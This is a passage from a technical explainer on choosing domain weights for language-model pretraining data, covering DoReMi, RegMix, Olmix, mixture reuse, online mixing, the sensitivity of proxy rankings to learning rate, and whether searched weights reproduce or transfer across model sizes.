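Taken literally, the maximum puts all the weight on whichever domain has the largest excess loss, and the minimum trains the proxy to reduce that loss. The goal is a model that isn't far behind the reference on any domain. In practice the program takes small steps on each side in turn. At every training step it draws a batch with equal amounts of text from each domain, measures the excess loss λᵢ for each domain (counting any token on which the proxy already beats the reference as zero), and updates the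 domain weights:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ·exp(η·λᵢ)  
pᵢ ← (1 − c)·pᵢ′/Σⱼpⱼ′ + c/m

Here η is the step size of this update (separate from the model's learning rate), *m* is the number of domains, and *c* is a small smoothing constant. The program then updates the proxy, scaling each domain's loss by its new weight.

Here is one update with three domains, equal starting weights and η = 1:

| Domain | Old weight | Excess loss | Multiplier exp(λ) | Old weight × multiplier | New weight |
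|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.333 | 0.2 | 1.221 | 0.407 | 0.307 |
| Code | 0.333 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.550 | 0.415 |
| Books | 0.333 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.368 | 0.278 |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 1.325. Smoothing with c = 0.001, the value Xie and colleagues used, changes the code weight by less than 0.0001. Smoothing is meant to keep every domain's weight slightly above zero, because a weight near zero would take a long time to recover by multiplication.

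If the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, code would end up with about 94% of the weight. They normally change, because a higher weight makes the proxy learn code faster, which lowers code's excess loss.

The program returns each domain's average weight over the whole run, not its final weight. On The Pile, a public text collection with 22 domains, the weights moved quickly for the first 50,000 steps and then settled. Some domains started with very high weights that soon fell. Because these early weights count toward the average, the result depends on how long the proxy trains. A domain with a weight of 0.5 for the first 50,000 steps and 0.1 after that would average 0.2 over 200,000 steps but 0.3 over 100,000. The program would not have used either average while training the proxy.

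### What DoReMi found on The Pile

Xie and colleagues used a proxy with 280 million weights to choose a mixture for a model with 8 billion. These are some of the changes it made to The Pile's default weights, which people had chosen by judgment:

| Domain | Default weight | DoReMi weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (general web pages) | 0.1121 | 0.6057 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 0.1247 | 0.1019 |
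| Wikipedia | 0.0919 | 0.0699 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.0042 | 0.0502 |
| GitHub | 0.0427 | 0.0179 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.1071 | 0.0046 |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 0.1052 | 0.0036 |

The large model trained on about 105 billion tokens. The learned weights cut the ArXiv portion from roughly 11 billion tokens to 0.4 billion and gave YouTube subtitles twelve times their default share, and few people would have guessed either change.

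Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, with one worked example in each prompt, rose from 20.03% with the default mixture to 26.56% with the new one. The model trained on the new mixture matched the default's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Perplexity improved on all 22 domains, even those that lost most of their text, perhaps because very predictable and very noisy domains need few examples. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

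The accuracy gain of 6.5 percentage points is the best result from four proxy model sizes. The other three gave gains of 1.1 to 2.5 points, and the largest proxy produced a very different mixture. All four beat the default, so the evidence that the method helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular set of weights.

A second test, on Google's GLaM dataset, supports this. GLaM's developers had tuned its domain weights on benchmark tasks, including some used in this test. Xie and colleagues started from equal weights and repeated the search, training each new reference model on the previous round's mixture. The weights settled within three rounds. Web pages got a weight of 0.51, against 0.42 in the tuned mixture, while conversations got 0.22 against 0.27 and books 0.17 against 0.20. The resulting model was about as accurate as one trained on the tuned mixture, though the search had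 used no benchmark results.

Xie and colleagues set the search's step size to 1 and its smoothing constant to 0.001 in every experiment, and they say they did not tune either extensively. In the example above, a step size of 2 would have raised the code weight to 0.50 after one update instead of 0.415. A full explanation of DoReMi's 0.6057 weight therefore still relies on two settings that have little justification.

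A proxy can produce useful domain weights without being a good model, so a reviewer can't judge the weights by how well the proxy performs. A 1-billion-parameter proxy had a higher average loss than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the default mixture, but its domain weights improved a new model of that size. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy performs worse because its training scales the losses instead of drawing more text from the favored domains.

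### From one proxy to a swarm

DoReMi gets its weights from a single proxy run. Many later methods train a swarm, a set of proxies that each use a different fixed mixture. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 512 proxies on mixtures of the 17 Pile domains that were still available without copyright problems. Each proxy is described as having 1 million weights and trained on 1 billion tokens. A program drew the mixtures at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate shares that sum to one. The distribution was based on the domains' natural sizes, and its spread was varied so that some mixtures were fairly even and others took nearly all their data from a few domains.

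The result was a table with 512 rows, each with 17 shares and a loss. Liu and colleagues fitted two regression models to it. One was linear:

predicted loss = ω₀ + ω₁p₁ + … + ω₁₇p₁₇

The other regression model was LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and can represent more complicated relationships. Once fitted, a regression model can predict the loss for a new mixture without any further training. A million predictions take less than ten seconds. The program averages the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and uses the result to train the large model.

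To test whether the rankings carried over, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models with 1 billion weights on new mixtures and compared their actual ranking with the predicted one. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. LightGBM reached 0.97 and the linear model 0.88. They estimated that the whole search took about a tenth of DoReMi's computation.

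The score was the validation loss on Pile-CC, a set of general web pages. Among the 64 larger models that Liu and colleagues trained, this loss was the best guide to benchmark results, though they had expected loss on Wikipedia to be.

This finding suggests trying Pile-CC alone. In their comparison of 1-billion-weight models, The Pile's default mixture averaged 45.1 on 14 benchmarks, DoReMi's weights and Pile-CC alone both averaged 46.8, and RegMix averaged 47.3. (They had to rescale DoReMi's published weights to fit 17 domains, which may have hurt its score.) The simple rule "use only web pages" therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement from the search. A developer who values explained settings would give up half a point by using the simple rule in this case.

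The number of proxies mattered more than how long each one trained. Training each proxy on more than about 0.25 billion tokens hardly improved the predictions, and 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion tokens each did better than 128 trained on 0.8 billion each.

Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that a proxy swarm has the same structure as an experiment on a food recipe, a kind of problem statisticians have studied for decades. Raising the share of one ingredient always lowers the share of others, so a domain's effect can only be measured relative to the domains it replaces. This structure also lets developers choose informative mixtures in advance instead of drawing them at random. In a simulation based on RegMix's public results, well-chosen mixtures recovered the relevant ranking with about 25% fewer proxy runs. *FastMix* (2026) replaces the large swarm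 with a gradient descent search and reports cutting the time from hundreds of GPU-hours to nearly one.

### Olmix and the choices behind a search

Anyone who builds a swarm has to decide how large the proxies should be, how many to train, which mixtures to give them, and how to turn the results into a final mixture. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, studied these decisions while developing the data mixture for Olmo 3. They compared six earlier methods on seven design choices and noted which choices had any empirical justification. The developers of those methods had rarely explained how they chose the number of proxies or the mixtures. Where they had given evidence, as for the regression model, they often disagreed.

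| Design choice | Six earlier methods | Olmix |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy size | 1 million to 410 million weights, or the target's own size | 30 million |
| Number of proxies | 4 to 512 | 3(m + 1) for m domains |
| Mixtures to try | Random draws, grids, or chosen as the search proceeds | Random draws around the natural shares |
| Regression model | LightGBM, log-linear, power law or Gaussian process | Log-linear |
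| What it predicts | One overall score, or one score per task | One score per task |
| Limit on repeated data | None | Yes |
| Choosing the final mixture | Search, gradient descent or exact solution | Exact solution with a penalty |

They then tested the options, mostly on web text divided into 24 topics. Their target models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The score was the average bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and general knowledge.

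To test the effect of proxy size, Chen and colleagues trained proxies and target models on the same mixtures and compared the rankings. Proxies with 1 million weights had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the targets, while those with 15 million or more had correlations of about 0.9. RegMix reported a correlation of 0.97 with "1M" proxies, but Chen and colleagues inspected its public code and found that the model was closer to 15 million weights. Part of the difference may be the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token and which RegMix leaves out of its count. A team that took "1M" literally could have built a much worse proxy than the one RegMix used.

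Chen and colleagues found that the number of proxies needed grows in proportion to the number of domains, m. They tested swarms of (m + 1) to 5(m + 1) proxies, for 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. With at least 3(m + 1) proxies, the chosen mixture was nearly as good as the best they had found. That minimum is 18 proxies for the five domains in the sample settings file, and would be 54 for RegMix's 17 domains, about a tenth of the number that Liu and colleagues trained.

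This figure applies to the log-linear regression model that Olmix uses. For each task *i*, the model predicts

fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ₁p₁ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ)

where cᵢ is a minimum score that no mixture can improve on, and each Aᵢⱼ measures how domain *j* affects task *i*. A negative value means that more text from the domain lowers the error. Chen and colleagues found that the best type of regression model depends on the size of the swarm. A power-law model fitted best with 25 proxies, the log-linear model was best from 75 upward, and LightGBM needed more than 118 to fit well. Earlier developers had used swarms of very different sizes, which may be why they recommended different models.

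An invented example with two domains and two tasks shows how the regression produces a precise share. Let *x* be the share of code, with the rest being web text, and suppose the fitted predictions are

coding task: 0.5 + exp(0.2 − 1.2x)  
trivia task: 0.6 + exp(−0.6 + 0.9x)

More code helps the first task and hurts the second. The predicted average of the two is lowest at x = 0.518, so that value goes into the settings file. Using 0.45 instead would worsen the average by only 0.002, so the last two digits matter very little. But if the developers counted the coding task twice, the best share would rise to 0.848. The value depends far more on the choice of tasks than on any property of code or web text.

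Olmix also limits how often the training run can repeat the same text. Earlier methods assumed an unlimited supply, but a mixture with 40% code is hard to use if code makes up 5% of the available text. A run as long as the whole collection would go through the code eight times, and heavy repetition makes models worse. The limit is

pⱼ ≤ k·Nⱼ/R

where Nⱼ is the number of tokens available in domain *j*, *R* is the length of the training run, and *k* is the number of times the run may use each piece of text. With k = 4, a domain of 20 billion tokens can have at most 8% of a run of 1 trillion tokens. If the final weight is exactly 0.08, a reviewer can explain it: the optimizer reached the limit. The same domain could have only 4% of a run twice as long.

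These limits affect the other domains too. As Chen and colleagues relaxed *k* from 2 to no limit, the share of software-development pages rose steadily and the share of literature fell. Literature had a larger share under the strict limit mainly because the more useful topics had run out of text. A reviewer who saw only the weights might conclude that literature was valuable training data.

Applying the limit only when choosing the final mixture worked best. When Chen and colleagues also limited the proxies' mixtures, the swarm covered a narrower range and the final model was worse (0.786 bits per byte against 0.765).

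The last design choice is how closely to trust the regression. The mixture with the best predicted score did not train the best model, because the regression has errors and the proxies are imperfect guides to the target. Olmix therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the natural shares p₀, and solves

minimize (1/n)·Σᵢ fᵢ(p) + λ·Σⱼ pⱼ·ln(pⱼ/p₀ⱼ), subject to pⱼ ≤ k·Nⱼ/R

where *n* is the number of tasks and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Chen and colleagues tried no penalty, 0.01 and 0.05, and the strongest was best. Since 0.05 was at the edge of the range they tried, an even stronger penalty might do better. The penalty also means that "it scored best" isn't quite the right description of an Olmix weight, which is a compromise between the best predicted score and the shares that the data came with.

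### Reusing old ratios

While preparing a model, developers keep adding data sources, removing them, rewriting their contents or dividing them into smaller topics. Repeating the whole search after each change would take a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues introduced mixture reuse. It freezes the ratios among the unchanged domains and treats them as a single combined domain. The new search only has to find that combined domain's total share and the shares of the domains that changed.

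They give an example with three domains that an earlier search had set to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The team then adds a fourth. A search over two items, the old group and the new domain, returns 0.4 and 0.6. The program multiplies the old ratios by 0.4, which gives a final mixture of

0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6

By the 3(m + 1) rule, this takes 9 proxies instead of 15, but it makes the file harder to interpret. The first domain's weight of 0.1 is the product of 0.25 from one search and 0.4 from another, and the team ran the first search before the fourth domain existed. No search compared 0.1 with other values for that domain alone, given the data in the final mixture.

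In a trial with five rounds of changes, ending with 64 domains, mixture reuse took 216 proxy runs while full searches took 832. Mixture reuse improved the average score by 11.6% over the natural shares, nearly as much as the 12.2% improvement from full searches. When Chen and colleagues limited the full searches to about as many runs as mixture reuse, the improvement was only 10.8%.

They also worked out when reuse is likely to fail. Assuming the log-linear model is correct, the loss in performance is at most

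C·κ·‖old ratios − best ratios after the change‖

where *C* is a constant and κ is large when the frozen domains and the recomputed ones affect the same tasks. They saw this when they added a large collection of code to the 24 web topics. The web topic on software development had earned its share when it was one of the few sources of help on coding tasks, and that share was far from the best one after the code arrived. Recomputing this topic along with the new code narrowed the gap. In the five-round trial, this selective version reached 12.0% with 272 runs. Somebody has to decide which old ratios to reopen, though, and Chen and colleagues have no general automatic method for this. The software-development topic is an easy case, but a less obvious overlap could leave an outdated ratio in the file.

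The Olmo 3 mixture shows how this works in a real project. Ettinger and colleagues built it in three rounds:

1. They searched for ratios among the 24 web topics and among the main sources. Their own web collection wasn't finished, so they ran the search on an older one, DCLM-Baseline, "expecting that learned preferences would transfer to our final web data".
2. They searched for ratios among programming languages. For this round they fixed the training text by hand at 75% web and 25% code, and varied only the languages within the code.
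3. They added scientific and other academic PDFs, divided into 24 topics, with the earlier ratios frozen. The PDFs had taken much longer to prepare than the other sources.

The web text changed in another way after the first round. DCLM-Baseline drops pages below a quality threshold, while Olmo 3 repeated the best pages in each topic up to seven times and discarded the worst. A topic's share in the final file was therefore found by a search on one set of pages but applied to another. The topics may be similar enough for this not to matter, but a reviewer can't tell from the share alone which pages the proxies trained on.

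On models with 1 billion weights, the web mixture improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte over the natural shares. It made 13 of 54 tasks worse, none by more than 0.035. Such losses are expected when a program minimizes an average, since it can trade a small loss on one task for a larger gain on another. When the team used a set of tasks focused on mathematics, coding or question answering, the search returned mixtures that favored those skills.

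The two published accounts of the method differ in some details. In the Olmix paper, Chen and colleagues recommend an exact solver with a penalty and say they used this configuration throughout Olmo 3's development. Ettinger and colleagues describe a guided search that starts from a chosen mixture, with a swarm of about five proxies per domain and a repetition limit of roughly four to seven. Someone reproducing the Olmo 3 weights from the Olmix paper alone might well get different numbers.

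### Weights that change during training

All of these methods fix the mixture before the large model starts training, while online methods adjust it during the run. In their survey, Chen, Miao and colleagues divide online methods into adaptive methods, which use only signals from the model in training, and externally guided methods, which use a separate controller, often one trained on a proxy. Adaptive methods need little extra compute, but they can follow opposite rules. ODM gives more weight to domains where the loss has been falling fastest, on the theory that the model is learning most from them. GRAPE gives more weight to domains where the loss is falling slowest, so that the model doesn't neglect them. Controllers can use more information, such as benchmark results, but they may work poorly when the target model differs from the proxy. Chen, Miao and colleagues find limited transfer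 in nearly all learned methods, both fixed and online.

In *REGMIX-D*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) extend RegMix to both kinds of mixture. They record each proxy's loss at several points during training and fit a regression that predicts the next loss from the current step, mixture and loss. The offline version uses the regression to set a schedule of mixtures before the large model starts training. The online version measures the large model's loss at each of five switching points and then chooses the next mixture.

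With 512 proxies, the online version averaged 48.4 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 47.4 for RegMix. Even with 128 proxies, both versions beat RegMix with 512. Zhao and colleagues found almost no difference between proxies with 1 million and 120 million parameters. They followed RegMix's setup, so their smallest proxy may also be larger than its name suggests.

The offline version produces a list of mixtures that a reviewer can read before training begins. In the online version, the settings file can specify when to switch mixtures and how to choose them, but the shares are set only during the run, so a reviewer would have to find them in the logs afterwards.

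## Do the numbers hold when the search is repeated or scaled up?

"The search found it" is a good reason for using a value only if a second search would find a similar value, or at least one that works as well. The DoReMi weights are a useful test case. Xie and colleagues repeated their 280-million-weight search on The Pile with a 1-billion-weight proxy, using the same data and search settings, and got a very different mixture:

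| Domain | Default weight | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (general web pages) | 0.1121 | 0.6057 | 0.1199 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 0.1247 | 0.1019 | 0.3289 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 0.0845 | 0.0113 | 0.1461 |
| Wikipedia | 0.0919 | 0.0699 | 0.0962 |
| Books3 | 0.0676 | 0.0224 | 0.0739 |
| StackExchange | 0.0929 | 0.0153 | 0.0452 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.0042 | 0.0502 | 0.0159 |

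Switching from one learned mixture to the other would replace 57% of the training text, about as much as switching from The Pile's default to the 280M mixture (58%). The two learned mixtures seem less alike than Xie and colleagues suggest when they describe them as similar except for which web domain has the most weight. For 8 of the 22 domains, one search raised the weight above the default and the other lowered it. The weight of PubMed Abstracts, for example, fell by 87% in one search and rose by 73% in the other.

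The 8-billion-parameter models trained on the two mixtures both had lower perplexity on every domain than the model trained on the default mixture. But the larger proxy's mixture raised average accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the smaller 280M proxy's. The model trained on the 280M proxy's mixture also had the lower perplexity of the two on all 22 domains, including PubMed Abstracts, although the other model's mixture had 13 times as much of that text. A reviewer therefore can't read a domain's weight as a measure of how much of that text the model needs.

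Xie and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that there may be several local optima (mixtures that no small change would improve), and different proxies may end up at different ones. The second is that DoReMi's way of training the proxy may work less well at larger sizes. The second explanation fits their results, since the 1B proxy performed poorly as a language model, while the 280M proxy did better than an ordinary model of its size on 19 of the 22 domains. Xie and colleagues report only one search at each size, so chance is also a possible explanation. They leave open why domain weights transfer between model sizes at all, and how far.

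Tests on the GLaM dataset show another problem with scaling up. Models trained with the weights from the second round of the search were slightly worse at 280M than those trained with the first-round weights, but better at 8B. A developer who had compared the two mixtures only at 280M, the proxy's size, would have picked the worse one for the 8B model.

### Can a search beat equal shares?

A search should at least beat a rule that needs no search. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five search methods against stratified sampling, which gives every domain the same share. They trained models with 160 million weights on six datasets, each made from two, three or seven domains of SlimPajama, a public text collection. Each search method could use up to ten extra full-length training runs to find its mixture.

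| Method | Datasets where it beat equal shares | Best change in perplexity | Worst change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | −0.73 | +0.55 |
| Grid search | 4 of 6 | −0.65 | +0.49 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 4 of 6 | −0.64 | +1.64 |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | −0.39 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 | −0.68 | +1.84 |
| Aioli (their own method) | 6 of 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 |

None of the five existing methods beat equal shares on every dataset. To find out why, Chen, Hu and colleagues showed that Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE all rely on the same kind of rule for how the next stage of training changes the loss on domain *i*:

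new lossᵢ = old lossᵢ − b·Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of domain *j*, *b* is a scaling factor, and Aᵢⱼ measures how much text from domain *j* lowers the loss on domain *i*. When fitted directly to training runs, this rule explained about 95% of the variation in loss, but the three methods used inaccurate values of *A*. DoReMi, for example, sets Aᵢⱼ to zero whenever *i* and *j* differ, which assumes that training on one domain never helps with another.

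This can only be part of the explanation, since the accuracy of *A* accounted for about half of the variation in how well the methods did. Grid search doesn't use such a rule and still lost on two datasets, probably because ten trials were too few for three or seven domains.

Aioli is an online method that estimates *A* during the main training run. It beat equal shares on all six datasets, by 0.27 perplexity points on average.

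In a second test, the five existing methods had to find their mixtures with half the computation of one full run. On the seven-domain dataset, the mixture from Data Mixing Laws led to a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 28.1 when the method had full-length runs and 26.4 for equal shares. On three of the six datasets, however, DoReMi found better mixtures with less computation than with full-length searches, so its search is probably unstable.

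These results are limited evidence against data-mixture search. Most of the runs were very short, at about 80 million tokens, and the score weighted every domain equally, which favors a mixture with equal shares.

Later results are more encouraging. In the Olmix study, which has the same first author as *Aioli*, searched mixtures improved 1B models by about 12% over the natural shares. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), two mixtures estimated from small runs scored 56 and 58 on the CORE benchmark, compared with 53 for equal shares, though scores on several other tests hardly changed. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mixture found with an 8B model beat a hand-tuned one when used to train a 16B model.

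The clearest evidence that mixture weights can transfer to larger models comes from robotics. *ProMix* (2026) describes a method similar to DoReMi that found weights for seven domains of robot data using a proxy model with 15 million parameters. The same weights beat equal shares by 7% to 11% in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each size. The search took 11 GPU-hours, while searching at the 7-billion-parameter size would have taken 192.

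Searches still fail sometimes. *AutoMixer* (2025) found that competing methods occasionally did worse than equal sampling. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for RegMix. On the 17 domains of The Pile, a model trained on RegMix's mixture averaged 48.2 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 45.8 for human-chosen weights. On a harder test with only GitHub code and Enron emails, RegMix averaged 33.2, compared with 37.7 for the human-chosen weights.

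Yuan and colleagues fault RegMix for assuming that mixtures keep the same ranking as the amount of training increases. In their experiments, some domains swapped ranks when they trained on ten times as much data. They were promoting their own method, but the example shows that a search program's success on one dataset is weak evidence about the values it returns on another.

### A small change in the proxy's learning rate

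The proxies' own training settings can also determine which data looks best. AI companies often divide this work between two teams. A data team trains a small model on each candidate dataset, using the same hyperparameters every time so that the comparison seems fair. A second team then tunes the large model's hyperparameters to suit the winning dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that the data team should therefore look for the dataset that does best after tuning:

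best dataset = argmin over i of [ min over λ of L_val(Dᵢ, λ) ]

Here Dᵢ is a candidate dataset, λ is the full set of hyperparameters, and L_val is the validation loss. A comparison that keeps λ fixed may pick a different dataset.

They tested how often this happens with 23 data recipes, which are different ways of choosing and cleaning training text:

- Ten used different mixtures of The Pile. Four kept Pile-CC at 70% and divided the rest between StackExchange and ArXiv, and six left out one domain each.
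- Three were well-known web collections: C4, DCLM-baseline and RefinedWeb.
- Six combined text that a quality filter had rated higher and lower, in ratios from 50:50 to 100:0.
- Four were versions of DCLM-baseline with stricter rules for removing repetitive text.

The proxies had 70 to 125 million weights, and the main target models had 774 million and 1 billion. For each recipe, the team tuned the target models over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight decay values. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

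In one comparison, the team trained a 125-million-weight model on DCLM-baseline and on one of the stricter versions, at two similar, reasonable learning rates. At the lower rate, DCLM-baseline did better on both validation loss and benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both. Each result is an average over three seeds. A data team's choice of dataset would have depended on a learning rate it probably hadn't thought much about.

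In a second example, from the quality-filter recipes, Wang and colleagues trained 1B models at a learning rate of 0.003, and the 70:30 mixture looked best. When they tuned the learning rate for each mixture, the 50:50 mixture was better by more than 0.05 in loss. This result also counts against explaining the 70:30 ratio by saying that higher-rated text makes a better model, since the 50:50 mixture had more of the lower-rated text.

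#### Why the ranking flips

Wang and colleagues explain the reversals by looking at a single training step. Let *g* be the gradient of the training loss, *v* the gradient of the validation loss, and *H* the matrix that describes how the validation loss curves. The change in validation loss after one step with learning rate η is approximately

ΔL_val ≈ −η·(v·g) + (η²/2)·(gᵀHg)

The first term measures how well the training text moves the model in the direction that helps on the validation text. The second term corrects for curvature and usually becomes a penalty when the step is too large. Because it contains η², it hardly matters at a very low learning rate but can determine the ranking at an ordinary one.

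For an invented example, suppose dataset A has v·g = 1.0 and gᵀHg = 40, while dataset B has 0.8 and 10. The predicted changes in loss are:

| Learning rate | Dataset A | Dataset B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.00098 | −0.00080 | A |
| 0.02 | −0.012 | −0.014 | B |

The ranking changes at a learning rate of η = 2·(1.0 − 0.8)/(40 − 10), or about 0.013. The closer two datasets are in the first term, the lower the learning rate at which they can swap ranks. Datasets with nearly equal shares would often be close in that term, so small differences between shares should be especially sensitive to the learning rate.

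#### Training proxies very slowly

Their remedy is to train the proxies with a very low learning rate, about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. This is one or two orders of magnitude below the usual rate and too slow to train a useful model, but it makes the curvature term small. If the rate were too low, the computer would round the updates to zero.

At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and the tuned target models was below 0.75. With a very low rate, the correlation between the 125-million-weight proxy and the 1B target rose above 0.95. Lowering the rate worked for three families of proxy models, and changing the batch size or weight decay made little difference. The low-rate rankings also varied less between seeds and settled early, with correlations above 0.95 after about 27% of the training steps.

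A team that ran proxies at the standard rate and kept only the top few recipes could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe would have given.

Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation. They added up the first term, v·g, over the first 2,000 steps of each proxy run. This total predicted the ranking of the tuned target models with a correlation of about 0.88, even at learning rates where the proxies' actual losses had a correlation below 0.4. They also proved that low learning rates preserve the ranking in random-feature models, which are simple networks in which only the last layer learns, but there is no such proof for language models.

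High correlations in other proxy studies don't necessarily contradict these findings. Olmix reported a correlation of about 0.9 between its proxies and 1B models, but it used one learning rate for all the 1B models. Its result shows that the ranking held when model size increased, but doesn't show whether it would hold after tuning.

The remedy was tested only on targets of up to 1 billion weights, and no run repeated any text, although developers often repeat their best sources. The 23 recipes were also mostly quite different from one another, so the result doesn't show that developers can use a proxy to choose between web shares of 0.61 and 0.58. A model trained this slowly mainly measures how closely the training text resembles the validation text, so the choice of validation text matters even more.

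### Why two searches may disagree

Suppose one search returns a web share of 0.61 and another returns 0.45. Both shares may work equally well, one search may have been noisy, or the best share may depend on a condition that differed between the searches. The settings file would look the same in all three cases, but a reviewer should respond to each differently.

#### Many settings are equally good

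Yuan and colleagues trained 1B models on four mixtures that gave Pile-CC very different shares:

| Mixture | Pile-CC share | Average on 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Their own method | 0.59 | 48.50 |
| DoReMi | 0.61 | 47.94 |
| RegMix | 0.87 | 48.22 |
| Pile-CC alone | 1.00 | 47.83 |

All four beat the human-chosen weights by at least two points but were within 0.7 points of each other. Yuan and colleagues say that only their method correctly identified Wikipedia as important, giving it a share of 0.31 compared with RegMix's 0.02. A lead of 0.28 points over RegMix, reported without a spread over seeds, is weak evidence for that claim.

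In a case like this, the explanation should cover a range instead of a single number. A developer could say that the model needs a lot of general web text, that any share above about 0.6 seems to work, and that the exact share was an arbitrary choice within that range. This is a good explanation if someone has tested the range.

#### The search was noisy

If the search was noisy, some values are better than others, but the search can't reliably find them. Yuan and colleagues plotted DoReMi's weights during a search and saw them swing sharply. This happens because the weights respond to the loss on each small batch, and the proxy model normally sees each piece of text only once. The final weights are averaged over the run, so they don't show these swings.

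Developers can use more computation to reduce the effect of noise by repeating the search with several seeds, averaging the results, or retesting the leading candidates, as Naganuma and colleagues did with their learning-rate schedules. It would be a mistake to explain a noisy value as though it reflected something about the data.

#### The best value depends on an unstated condition

The third possibility is that both searches are right for their own conditions. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) reports that reusing DoReMi's published weights didn't give the published benefit. The new models used a different tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of 256,000. The team later obtained weights recomputed for its tokenizer. DoReMi's developers suspected that the tokenizer affects which weights are best,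 but the reason wasn't known.

Part of the reason may be that Xie and colleagues count shares in tokens, and a different tokenizer turns the same code or prose into a different number of tokens. A settings file could list both the tokenizer and the domain weights without showing that changing the tokenizer makes the weights out of date.

The starting mixture can matter too. In the GLaM experiment, where each round started from the previous round's mixture, the weight for forums fell from 0.16 in the first round to 0.04 in the second, so a team that stopped after one round would have used four times as much forum text. Other settings can have similar effects. In Naganuma and colleagues' experiments, changing the weight decay changed which learning-rate schedule was best.

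The evidence on model size is mixed. *Domain2Vec* (2025) describes a test of six mixtures of two sources, in steps of 20 percentage points. The mixtures ranked almost the same for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion weights when the validation text was the same, but the rankings varied widely between validation texts. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that larger models do best with a larger share of knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code.

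Both findings could be true, because six widely spaced mixtures could keep the same order even if the best share moved from 0.58 to 0.63. A small model may therefore be reliable for choosing whether a source should make up 20% or 60% of the text, but not precise enough to set that share to two decimal places.

#### How to tell them apart

A reviewer needs two kinds of experiment. One repeats the whole search and changes only the random seed. The other trains new models with both values, using several seeds for each value, first under the original conditions and then with one condition changed.

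| Explanation | Repeating the search with new seeds | Training on both values, same conditions | Training on both values, one condition changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many values are equally good | Values often differ | Scores differ no more than they do between seeds | Scores are usually still about equal |
| The search was noisy | Values differ | One value is clearly better | The same value is usually still better |
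| An unstated condition matters | Values agree | The value found under these conditions is better | The other value is better |

More than one explanation can apply, so real results may be less tidy. Comparing the scores the two searches reported also isn't enough, because each search picked its value partly for having a lucky score.

The two DoReMi mixtures are probably not equally good, since the 8B models trained on them differed by more than four points in accuracy. Choosing between the other two explanations would require experiments that Xie and colleagues don't report. Repeating the 280M search with new seeds would show whether the 0.6057 weight is stable, and training 1B models on both mixtures would show whether the larger proxy's weights are better at that size.

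The first of these experiments, three repeats of the 280M search, would take about 24% of the computation needed to train the 8B model. Confirming the result in the 8B model would require a full training run for each combination of mixture and seed.

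## How much can a few readable numbers change a model?

A difference between the values two searches return matters only as far as it changes the model. Readers can sometimes judge this in advance. They can expect trouble from a learning rate ten times too high and worry less about the exact shape of the schedule, which mattered little compared with the base rate in Naganuma and colleagues' experiments. Exact data shares also seem to matter little, since Yuan and colleagues' four mixtures scored about equally well despite very different shares of web pages. But an average over benchmarks can hide a large and sometimes abrupt change in a model's knowledge of one subject.

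### A share with a threshold

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how much a model learns from a small, fact-filled source mixed into ordinary web text. They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so that no model could work these out from other text. A program turned each fact into a sentence, choosing among five templates and reshuffling the sentences every time a biography appeared. The rest of the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. The team tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checking whether it completed the sentence exactly.

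In one experiment, models with 410 million weights were trained on text in which 1.28 million biographies made up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the total. At the first three shares, the models recalled almost none of the 6.4 million facts in the biographies. At 40%, they recalled about 80%, or roughly 5 million. A developer who had tried only the first three shares would have had little reason to expect this increase.

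Models with 70 million weights, trained on 320,000 biographies, similarly recalled almost nothing at shares up to 0.25 and began to improve steadily only above 0.3. The team also found thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. The jump also appears in the validation loss, which would register partial progress, so it isn't just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong.

In tests by Gu and colleagues, longer training did not make up for a smaller share. They trained the 70-million-weight model at a share of 0.2 for 16 times as long. It was shown each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. The 410-million-weight model did no better at the same share after four times the usual training.

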